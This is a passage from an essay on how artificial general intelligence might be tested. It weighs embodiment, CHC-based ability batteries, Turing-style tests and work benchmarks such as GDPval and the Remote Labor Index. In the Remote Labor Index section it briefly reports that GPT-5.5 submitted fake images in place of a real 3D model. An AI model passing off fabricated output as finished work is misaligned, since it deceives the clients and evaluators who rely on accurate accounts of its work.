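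Neither example shows that the planner needs a body of its own. An architect can work from a drawing marked with the ceiling height, and most people learn which mushrooms are poisonous without eating them. Tan and Jaiswal also answer the objection that controlling a body is robotics and not AGI, an objection that is one reason some ability tests leave out motor skills. They reply that the same reasoning could exclude vision and language too. They have a fair point that the boundary is arbitrary, but it doesn't settle where the boundary should go.

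Their argument about how to demonstrate AGI is stronger. Since no test of AGI is generally accepted, they expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced until an AI system has successfully controlled a robot for a long time in uncontrolled real-world situations. This forecast about what will persuade people could be right even if the embodiment thesis is false.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, call embodied AI a necessary step towards AGI. In their view, an intelligent agent has to perceive, act, remember and keep learning from the results of its actions, whereas a language model learns mostly from a fixed collection of text. But they define embodiment very broadly, to include anything that perceives, interacts with and learns from its environment, such as an intelligent router that manages traffic on a telephone network. Tan and Jaiswal's definition also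 allows virtual environments. If a router counts as embodied, a software agent that learns from running its own programs probably does too, and AGI could be embodied without doing physical tasks such as cooking.

The most detailed test from this side is the Tong test, named after the Chinese character for "general". Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, which first appeared online in 2023, list five things that an AGI evaluation should look for:

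- **Infinite tasks.** The system can handle an unlimited range of tasks that nobody defined in advance.
- **Self-driven task generation.** It decides what needs doing without detailed instructions.
- **Value alignment.** Its choices reflect human values, such as safety.
- **Causal understanding.** It grasps how physical and social causes limit what it can do.
- **Embodiment.** It takes part in human life through a physical or virtual form.

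The test puts a system in a simulated home, where a cup may stand at the edge of a table, a baby may be crying on the floor, or a small child may ask for sharp scissors. In the cup scene, nobody gives the system a goal, so moving the cup to safety counts as evidence that the system values safety. Software builds new scenes by recombining objects, people and events, which makes the test harder to rehearse for. The system receives separate levels for values, vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning.

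Unprompted action is a useful addition to the household tests, most of which begin with an order. But the support for embodiment is thin. Peng and colleagues argue mainly that AGI should serve people and so must take part in their lives, which is more a reason to want a useful machine than an account of intelligence. Their platform also has an adapter that supplies any ability a system lacks from a built-in library. A language model could therefore use a vision program from the library, which seems to break the single-system rule. And because the world is simulated, even a perfect score would not establish whether the system could handle real objects, such as a wet plate.

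### Evidence from people and from language models

If thinking depends on a body, then people whose bodies let them sense or do less should think less well about at least some things. Pavlick (2023) also treats the question as empirical in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*. Informed people disagree about how much grounding contributes to human meaning, so researchers should check whether systems without grounding behave differently.

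Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment on kittens by Richard Held and Alan Hein. In each pair, one kitten walked and turned a carousel while the other rode in it and saw much the same scenes. Only the kittens that walked developed normal vision, as tested by visually guided movements such as reaching out a paw towards an approaching surface. The riders caught up after a couple of days of moving freely. The experiment is good evidence that kittens need to move to learn to use their eyes, but we can infer little from it about reasoning.

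Evidence from blind people is more relevant. *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people. Participants ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed on everything except colour. According to the summary in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows.

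Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. If they had memorised descriptions instead, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people find the easiest of these features to put into words. Knowing that a bat is a mammal suggests that it has fur, but an animal's relatives give little clue to its colour.

Other studies found a similar pattern. *Haptic Compensation* also describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people share substantial knowledge but differ in fine detail, especially about animals. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of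 vision*, blind and sighted people's judgements of similarity matched least for birds, yet the blind participants' brains had areas specialised for living things.

So people can learn most things about the visible world without seeing it, though they miss some of the details that sight supplies. But blindness removes only one sense. Harnad anticipated this evidence in 1991. He accepted that a person can lack vision and have an intact mind, but thought it unlikely that a mind could survive the loss of every sense.

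Research on severe motor impairment tests a different part of the thesis. Von Gontard and colleagues (2002) gave intelligence tests to 96 children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. Their average score was in the normal range and no lower than that of their healthy siblings. Some had mild forms and could walk, so the average includes participants whose ability to move varied widely.

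In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman he called Madeleine, who was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy, and at 60 had never used her hands for anything. She knew books only from recordings and from people reading to her. Sacks found her eloquent, well read and exceptionally intelligent. With encouragement, she then learned to use her hands and took up sculpture.

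Defenders of the embodiment thesis reply that people like Madeleine have still had sensory lives. Dreyfus pointed out that she had a body with a front and a back, and that other people moved it through the world. She could also hear, feel hunger and be touched. The reply is correct, and it is decisive for people who became paralysed as adults, since they had decades of ordinary experience first. For people with lifelong impairments, it works only by weakening the thesis. Dreyfus had argued that intelligence needs a body more or less like ours, with skills learned by using it. Madeleine had done very little of that learning, which leaves only the claim that intelligence needs some sensory life.

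No human case can test this weaker claim, because nobody grows up without any senses, but language models trained only on text come close enough to that condition to test it. If sensory experience is necessary, they should have trouble with concepts that depend heavily on the senses and on movement, however much text they are trained on.

Xu and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words on many scales with ratings from language models. The models matched people best on features unrelated to the senses, such as how pleasant a word is. They matched less well on sensory features, and worst on motor ones, such as how strongly a word involves the hands or feet. Models that had also learned from images did better on the visual features. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*,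 welcomed the study as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through the senses.

This is probably the best evidence for the thesis, but it supports only a limited version. The advantage from images suggests that sensory data helps even when the system never moves or acts. Further training may also close some of the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their predictions of the rest, although those ratings still come from people's bodily experience. A poor match with human ratings also doesn't show that a model can't think, since a model that gives the wrong rating for how much the word "kick" involves the foot may still correctly predict what happens to a kicked ball.

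### Acquiring, having and displaying intelligence

The evidence gives different answers depending on what the body is supposed to be for.

Humans need neither sight nor much voluntary movement to acquire intelligence. Proudfoot (2017) recounts in *Child Machines* that Turing foresaw two ways to educate a machine: as a disembodied brain that plays chess and cracks codes, or as a humanoid robot that roams the countryside. The disembodied approach has got much further with language and mathematics. But the models built this way learned from people with bodies, rather as Madeleine learned from people who could see. They are evidence that a system can do a great deal without its own body, but not that intelligence this broad could arise if nobody had ever had a body.

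Having intelligence seems to require even less of a body. People who lose nearly all movement in adulthood can go on thinking and writing, so people don't need a working body to keep abilities they already have. No one knows whether someone who lost every sense could go on thinking for long.

A system most needs a body when it has to display its intelligence, and even then only for some abilities. It can show that it understands a recipe by answering questions about it, but to show that it can slice garlic, it has to slice some, and a borrowed robot arm is enough for that.

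## The case for testing mental abilities without a body

People who want tests that don't require a body think a robot's weak grip shouldn't count against its intelligence, just as a chef with both arms in plaster is no less intelligent for being unable to make an omelette. A robot that plans the meal well and chooses the right pan, but drops the eggs because of its weak grip, would still fail a cooking test.

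Psychologists who design tests for people have long worried about score differences that come from something other than what the test is meant to measure. Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, calls this construct-irrelevant variance. A mathematics exam has this fault if candidates lose marks because they can't read a diagram, which is one reason examiners make special arrangements for people with poor sight. Leaving physical tasks out of an AGI test is a similar but much larger arrangement, which keeps the lack of a body from lowering a system's score for mental ability.

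Testing without a body brings the opposite risk, poor coverage, which Kyllonen calls construct underrepresentation. Four of the seven demands in the pasta dinner combined thinking with moving, and a test without a kitchen omits all four. Anyone who drops physical tasks therefore needs another way to show that the remaining tasks cover mental abilities. The most detailed attempt to show this takes its list of abilities from CHC theory.

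### How psychologists mapped mental abilities

CHC theory starts from Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Spearman attributed this to a single general ability. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone gave college students a broader set of tests and found narrower abilities as well, such as verbal comprehension and spatial visualisation.

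Researchers find these abilities with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden abilities that could explain the correlations between scores. If people's vocabulary scores correlate strongly with their reading scores but only weakly with their scores at mentally rotating shapes, the method will tend to put vocabulary and reading under one ability and rotation under another.

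Raymond Cattell and John Horn separated fluid intelligence, which people use on new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed 460 datasets from almost a century of research and arranged the results in three layers, with a general factor at the top, eight broad abilities such as visual perception in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The grouping depended partly on what Kyllonen calls informed but subjective judgement.

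Cattell, Horn and Carroll never agreed on a joint theory. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, compares the combination of their theories to an arranged marriage. The test author Richard Woodcock negotiated the shared name, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, in 1999, mainly to make the tests then in development easier to discuss. Carroll thought the general factor might reflect something real in the brain, while Horn dismissed it as a statistical abstraction. McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories, in the plural.

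Critics have also called the theory circular, because test publishers designed a leading set of intelligence tests around it and researchers then used results from those tests to confirm it. McGrew agrees that this criticism was fair in the early years but considers it out of date. A later analysis of 66 tests from six sets, with data from more than 3,900 people, supported the theory's classification of all but one of the tests.

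Factor analysis can only find abilities that somebody has tested, and this limitation matters more for AGI. Many of the early tests were samples of schoolwork. Kyllonen quotes a researcher behind a rival model, who says the method gives back "only what we put into it". CHC theory is therefore good evidence about how the tested abilities group together, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete.

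### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* turned this map into a test in October 2025. Its first author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and its 32 other authors include McGrew and Gary Marcus, even though Marcus had put cooking on his own list in 2022. A system can earn up to ten points for each of ten abilities, and a total of 100 means AGI. The table gives a sample task for each ability and the points that two OpenAI models received.

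| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread takes to bake | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities when only some have direct flights between them | 0 | 7 |
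| Working memory | Work out whether the fridge is on the left when you face the kitchen window | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the path a zip must follow to close a suitcase | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
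| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points, 17 of them from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing, and another ten from sight and hearing. Still, 29 of its 57 points come from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which a model can learn from text. On the other seven abilities, it scored 28 out of 70, or 40%.

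The test divides each ability into parts with their own points, and some of the weights are surprising. Planning, which a cook needs constantly, is worth one point in the whole test, while the quality of the system's synthetic voice is worth three. The authors accept that other weightings would be reasonable, that their examples are in English and tied to particular cultures, and that the knowledge questions cover only some subjects.

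The pass mark is higher than the phrase "a well-educated adult" suggests. Sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates could not answer both. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that a full score describes someone who has mastered everything in the test, so a machine could match most graduates and still score below 100%.

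The test is a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed file of questions. Graders can rephrase the examples or write new ones, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers. This flexibility also means that two graders may give the same model different scores.

The scores are also old. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since surpassed. Newer models probably do better, particularly on reasoning and vision, but estimating their totals from other benchmarks would defeat the purpose of testing each ability separately.

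### The missing senses and skills

The authors left out motor skill and touch because they wanted to test the mind itself, not the equipment it senses and moves with. CHC theory only partly supports this decision. According to Kyllonen, Carroll placed psychomotor, tactile and kinaesthetic abilities (skilled movement, touch, and the sense of one's own movement) outside the study of cognition, but the combined CHC model includes them. McGrew reports that Cattell put touch and control of movement in the same class as sight and hearing.

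One possible argument for leaving out some of these abilities is that the evidence for them is thinner. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a version of the CHC model with 17 broad abilities, three of them unconfirmed, including tactile processing. But the stated reason for leaving them out is different, and the test doesn't follow it consistently. Sight and hearing need sensors too, and together they are worth 20 points. GPT-4 scored zero on both because it could not process images or sound at all. A synthetic voice and a moving mouse pointer are outputs, much as a moving hand is.

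In practice the test covers whatever a system can do through a computer with a camera, microphone, loudspeaker and mouse. That boundary is sensible for testers, since most laboratories have computers and few have good robot hands. But it doesn't separate mind from body, and it partly supports Tan and Jaiswal's complaint that the usual reason for excluding movement could also exclude vision.

The score depends heavily on which abilities are tested. If the test added touch, kinaesthetic sense and psychomotor skill at ten points each, and GPT-5 scored zero on all three, its score would fall from 57% to 44% (57 points out of 130). Kyllonen, writing for an OECD project on AI, robots and future work, would instead shorten the list, suggesting that we would learn little about machines from tests of memory, hearing and processing speed. Without working memory, memory storage, hearing and speed, GPT-5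 would have 44 points out of 60, or 73%. All three versions draw on the same psychological research, so we can't decide what belongs in an AGI test from CHC theory alone.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes the broader objection that putting the mental above the physical is a value judgement. It finds one 2023 framework's exclusion of physical tasks puzzling, because such tasks seem no harder to specify than others. A task such as "make an omelette in this kitchen" is indeed no harder to write down, but running it as a test requires a robot, a kitchen and a way to tell whether a failure came from poor planning or poor physical control.

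Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Under their definitions, AGI could arrive well before a machine that can replace a cook.

### How an average hides a zero

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, meaning it could not retain new information from one day to the next. A person with that condition would need constant help, yet the zero takes only ten points off the total, so a system could score 90% with the same defect. *A Definition of AGI* calls this a form of "amnesia" and recommends reporting all ten scores, because the total can mislead. The paper also compares intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is an argument against adding up the points at all.

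This problem can mislead people about partial scores, as when they read 57% as "more than halfway". It does not affect the verdict on whether a system is AGI, because a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every area.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way to combine the scores. It uses the generalised mean, which for *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

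The number *p* controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean (multiply the *n* scores together and take the *n*th root). When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, in which low scores count most. A system with 90% on one ability and 10% on another would get 50%, 30% and 18% under these three means. Fourati calculates the score for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

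| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati starts from an average of 58% for GPT-5, but the one-point difference from the total above matters little. On the stricter measure, GPT-5 is about a quarter of the way to AGI instead of more than half.

The new measure keeps a zero from being hidden in an average, but it makes the overall score depend heavily on that zero. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's 16% depends on the number chosen. If GPT-5 had scored just 1% on memory storage, its geometric mean would be about 39%. Fourati also imagines a successor that is identical except for a 30% score on memory storage. Its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but by the same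 formula its geometric mean would rise from 16% to roughly 55%. A single score shouldn't have that much influence unless graders can measure it very reliably.

Graders may disagree about what counts as memory. Software that saves notes about a user and looks them up later can recall a shopping list. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness, and argues that they break down when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. That may be right, but people rely on written aids too, such as diaries and shopping lists. GPT-5 also took the tests in a mode that lets it reason in writing before it answers, which likewise uses a strength to support a weaker ability. The test needs a clearer rule about which aids belong to the system.

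Fourati supports the new measure by noting that its results are close to the models' scores on some difficult reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 24% on the new measure and 10% to 18%, depending on the model version, on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its makers made the questions.

### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

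Google DeepMind left physical tasks out of its requirements for AGI two years before Hendrycks and colleagues did. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, ranks systems by how general they are and how well they perform cognitive tasks. It classed the best models of the time as "emerging AGI", according to the summary in *AGI Defined*. To reach the next level, "competent", a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

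Morris and colleagues thought that physical skill makes a system more general but shouldn't be a precondition for AGI. They observed that most definitions focused on non-physical tasks and that machines' physical abilities lagged behind their mental ones. They also allowed that a system might need a body to learn some mental skills, in which case embodiment would matter as a route to AGI.

The better reason to leave out physical tasks is that physical ability isn't a precondition for general intelligence. A person who can't use their hands is still generally intelligent, so a definition that requires hands would exclude some of the people it is modeled on. The fact that machines lag at physical tasks would be a poor reason on its own, since a test that leaves out whatever machines do badly is easy to pass.

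The levels don't specify which cognitive tasks to use. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a DeepMind framework meant to help choose them in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. The framework draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science and names ten abilities that the researchers "hypothesize" will be important. They include perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and metacognition, part of which is monitoring one's own thinking. The full paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes testing systems on held-out tasks, which developers have not seen, and reporting a profile of each system's performance across the abilities.

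A profile shows when a system scores zero on an ability, but somebody still has to decide which profiles count as AGI. The framework also needed tests, so DeepMind launched a public competition to create them. The framework can include physical tasks, because Burnell and Kelly define one of the ten abilities, "generation", as producing outputs "such as text, speech and actions". Clicking a button and slicing garlic are both actions, so how much of the physical world the framework covers will depend on which actions the test designers choose.

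### Two tests that dropped their physical task

In December 2024, Marcus took cooking out of a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% confident to expect to break even.

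The tasks include Marcus's earlier ones about films, novels, computer code and mathematical proofs. A system must also master new video games within hours, write obituaries without made-up facts and write legal briefs without made-up cases. The last three tasks are to write books, write screenplays and make scientific discoveries good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar and a Nobel Prize, respectively. Ten entirely separate systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed.

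Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, out of their bet because they did not want it to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Both reasons make sense for a bet between two people about software. Leaving out physical tasks also lets the judges consider whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, without waiting for better robotic hands.

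But Marcus and Brundage also agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence, and the exchange looks worse for that purpose. They removed a task that most adults can do and kept three prize-level tasks that almost no adult can do. A system may miss only two tasks, so it must complete at least one of those three, and nearly every human would fail. The prize-level tasks are also harder to judge than cooking, because critics disagree about whether a novel is great much more than diners disagree about whether pasta is cooked.

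The deadline is a year away. The film, novel and proof tasks look achievable for the same reasons as in Marcus's 2022 list, so the result could depend on how the judges assess the prize-level work.

Matthew Barnett went further and replaced a whole battery with a conversation. Barnett came to regard the four-part Metaculus question, with its model Ferrari, as out of date and wrote a new one that he considered clearer and more thorough. Metaculus has kept the old question open. The new one requires only a Turing test, but a much tougher one than the five-minute games that language models have passed:

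- It lasts at least two hours.
- The judges, and the humans who compete with the machine, are experts on current AI systems and how they fail.
- The judges try hard to expose the machine, and the humans try hard to prove that they are human.

The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human competitors. With five competitors, half the judges need to rank it above only one of them. If the judges couldn't tell the six apart and ranked them at random, five judges in six would put the machine above at least one human. A machine could therefore pass even if it were noticeably less convincing than a person.

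The new question drops the model kit and two fixed sets of exam and programming questions, which developers could train for. Expert judges can ask about anything where they suspect a weakness, including how to rescue a burning sauce. But they can't find out whether the machine could physically rescue the sauce, whereas the model kit at least tested whether it could handle small parts.

Barnett's question also has a problem like that of the chef in plaster. A system might have every mental ability on Hendrycks's list and still fail because it can't hide that it is a machine, perhaps because it multiplies large numbers instantly or knows too much about medieval law. Imitating a person is a skill too, and like grip strength, it has little to do with general intelligence.

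## The case for using paid work as the test

Someone who hires a bookkeeper wants the accounts to balance and doesn't care whether the bookkeeper could pass for human. People who would use paid work to test for AGI judge machines the same way. They can take their tasks from government lists of hundreds of occupations, which describe the duties and record the wages. Statisticians compile these lists for reasons that have little to do with AI, so nobody picked the entries to make machines look good or bad. An occupation list is probably the best sampling frame for human abilities that anyone has compiled, and it comes with a standard of success because somebody already pays for the work.

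### Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's charter

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005. To pass, machines must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. Researchers can track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) called the employment test even more demanding than a test in which a robot earns a university degree.

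The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include convention planner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The last two are physical work, so a machine that could only type would fail part of the test. Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of these jobs, rather than a separate machine for each, which is close to the single-system rule.

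OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets a higher standard than Nilsson's for each job, because a machine has to outperform people and not just do the job acceptably. But it requires only "most" of the work, and the definition leaves unclear whether that means most occupations, most working hours or most wages. OpenAI published new principles in 2026 that put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

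### From a list of occupations to a score

To turn either definition into a test they can run, designers choose a list of occupations, decide which ones to include, and collect real tasks from people who do those jobs. They then give the tasks to an AI system and ask human judges to compare its work with a professional's.

OpenAI's own version is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. The list of tasks in each occupation came from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and an AI model labelled each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on frequent and important tasks.

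Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. A typical task has a request, some reference files and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human's without being told which was which. These graders could sometimes guess, because the model Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

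Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The score also counts all losses equally. When other experts reviewed a sample of the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic, which includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. A much larger share was usable but weaker than the professional's work.

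The second test is the Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) decided against using O\*NET because it describes the continuing duties of long-term employees. Some of its activities, such as retrieving information from electronic sources, are also so common that covering them proves little. The researchers instead used the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and bought samples of past projects from the freelancers. One client wanted five short animations of a pair of earbuds, and another wanted three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for a flat.

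Three evaluators decide by majority whether the AI's work meets the client's brief at least as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Range | 44 occupations | 23 of Upwork's 64 categories |
| Median time for a professional | 4 hours | 11.5 hours |
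| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Best AI score in the 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Both scores in the last row measure how often the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's. GPT-5 was evaluated on both tests and had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but an automation rate of only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap is not due to different models. In 2025, then, AI seemed close to matching professionals on one test drawn from paid work, yet seemed able to do almost nothing a client would pay for on the other.

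The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. GDPval's tasks are shorter and come with full instructions, and many require research and writing. The Remote Labor Index has far more video, 3D modelling and design. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving it out makes the index more useful for tracking progress, but its automation rate underestimates how much of Upwork's work AI can do.

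Neither test is a random sample from its list, so the simple arithmetic for random tasks doesn't apply. GDPval favours occupations with large wage bills, and the Remote Labor Index depends on which freelancers were willing to sell their old work. Within the chosen occupations, GDPval's 220 graded tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks O\*NET lists, or 14%.

### Thirteen months on the Remote Labor Index

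Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* announced a large improvement in 2026, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) put at 16.1% in July. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3%.

| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
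| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The leading agent went from completing one project in forty to about two in five. Better models account for only part of this improvement, because the software around them also changed. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, a second AI agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. That could help a lot, since many of the failures in 2025 were careless. Evaluators found corrupted or unusable files in nearly 18% of the work, and some videos ran eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

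Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals. The July figure covers 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the run. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, the figure would be 14.6%.

The quality of the judging matters more as scores rise. Mazeika and colleagues reported that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful judging because almost every project failed. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. This doesn't mean the evaluators were guessing. At a score of 41%, there are many more close calls. AI judges can't yet replace human evaluators, since 新智元 reports that they overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model itself.

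Different work tests can also rank the same models differently. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. But Opus 5.5 was still slightly ahead on GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A high score also doesn't mean that a model could hold down a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

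### Manual and unpaid work

Neither test includes Nilsson's cleaner or roofer's helper. GDPval excludes manual labour, and the Remote Labor Index excludes any project that requires it, even local photography. Some of GDPval's 44 occupations involve physical work, such as registered nursing, but the test covers only the part of a nurse's job that ends in a digital file, so a model could get full marks without being able to take a patient's blood pressure.

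This leaves out a large share of the economy. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. They used O\*NET surveys to rule out occupations in which people, for example, work outdoors every day or often operate vehicles or machinery. The other 63% is a rough upper estimate of the share of physical jobs, since some jobs must be done in person but take little physical effort. They also found that people can do a smaller share of jobs from home in poorer countries.

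An AI system that outperformed people at every job they can do from home, but at no others, would fall short of the "most" work that OpenAI's definition requires, whether we count jobs (37%) or wages (46%). The wage figure is close enough to half that classifying jobs differently could push it over. Still, on these estimates, the charter's definition probably requires some physical work, even though OpenAI's own test includes none.

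The occupation list includes plenty of physical work, but coverage of it is poor because of how the designers selected from the list. Computer work is easier to test, but they could add a cleaner's or cook's tasks without changing the basic method.

Unpaid work is a harder problem because the list leaves it out. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou pointed out that national income falls if a man marries his housekeeper or his cook. She may do the same work as before, but it no longer counts because he has stopped paying her. Most cooking and childcare is done at home without pay, so a test that weights tasks by total pay gives them too little weight or none.

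Paid jobs can stand in for some of this, since occupation lists include cooks and childcare workers, but the match is only partial. A restaurant cook usually works in a familiar kitchen from a set menu, while someone making dinner at home may have to use whatever is in the fridge and watch a toddler at the same time. Raising a child also requires remembering and adapting to one person for years, and no project on a freelancing website requires anything similar.

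### Economic value and general intelligence

It's not clear why paid work should be the test of AGI, since something can be valuable without being generally intelligent, or generally intelligent without being valuable to an employer. A spreadsheet program can be worth billions of dollars without having general intelligence, and a bright ten-year-old who has it would be no use to an accounting firm.

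The usual reply is that a work test requires breadth. Mazeika and colleagues compare AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living. When those people retrained, the calculator could not do their new jobs, because it lacked their general mental skills. A system that could do all current remote work, without being tailored to the test, would probably have many of those skills and be able to learn new jobs as they appeared.

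The reply is convincing only if the scoring rewards breadth. The most expensive project in the Remote Labor Index cost $22,500, out of a total of about $144,000. A product that could do only that project would score 16% by dollar value but 0.4% by number of projects. Manus, the best agent in 2025, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, because it succeeded mainly at cheaper ones. Counting each project or occupation equally therefore measures generality better, though total wages may be more useful for studying the economy.

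A wide range of job titles can also exaggerate the range of abilities being tested. An architect, an animator and a market researcher do different work, but all three can read a written brief and produce a computer file. The Remote Labor Index also doesn't require a single system to do all the work. In the 2025 tests, agents could use separate programs to generate images, speech and video. Freelancers use software too, so this seems fair as a test of whether a client would accept the work, but it is less clear that the result shows the ability of a single system.

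Covering many occupations doesn't help the ten-year-old, who would score close to zero on both tests. The comparison is with professionals in dozens of fields, and no individual person could match them all either. A very high score across varied occupations would therefore be good evidence of general intelligence, but a low score is weak evidence against it, because the system may lack only professional training.

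The claim about new jobs is the most important part of the reply, but neither test checks it directly, because both use tasks based on work that professionals already know how to do. To find out whether an AI system could move into new occupations, as people who once competed with calculators did, testers would have to give it work that did not exist when its developers trained it.

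## The case that no fixed list of tasks is enough

Work that is new to a system doesn't stay new once testers publish it. Critics of fixed lists argue that no battery, however long, could establish general intelligence. They have three objections, which people often run together:

- A machine could pass any finite test by looking up answers that people had recorded for it.
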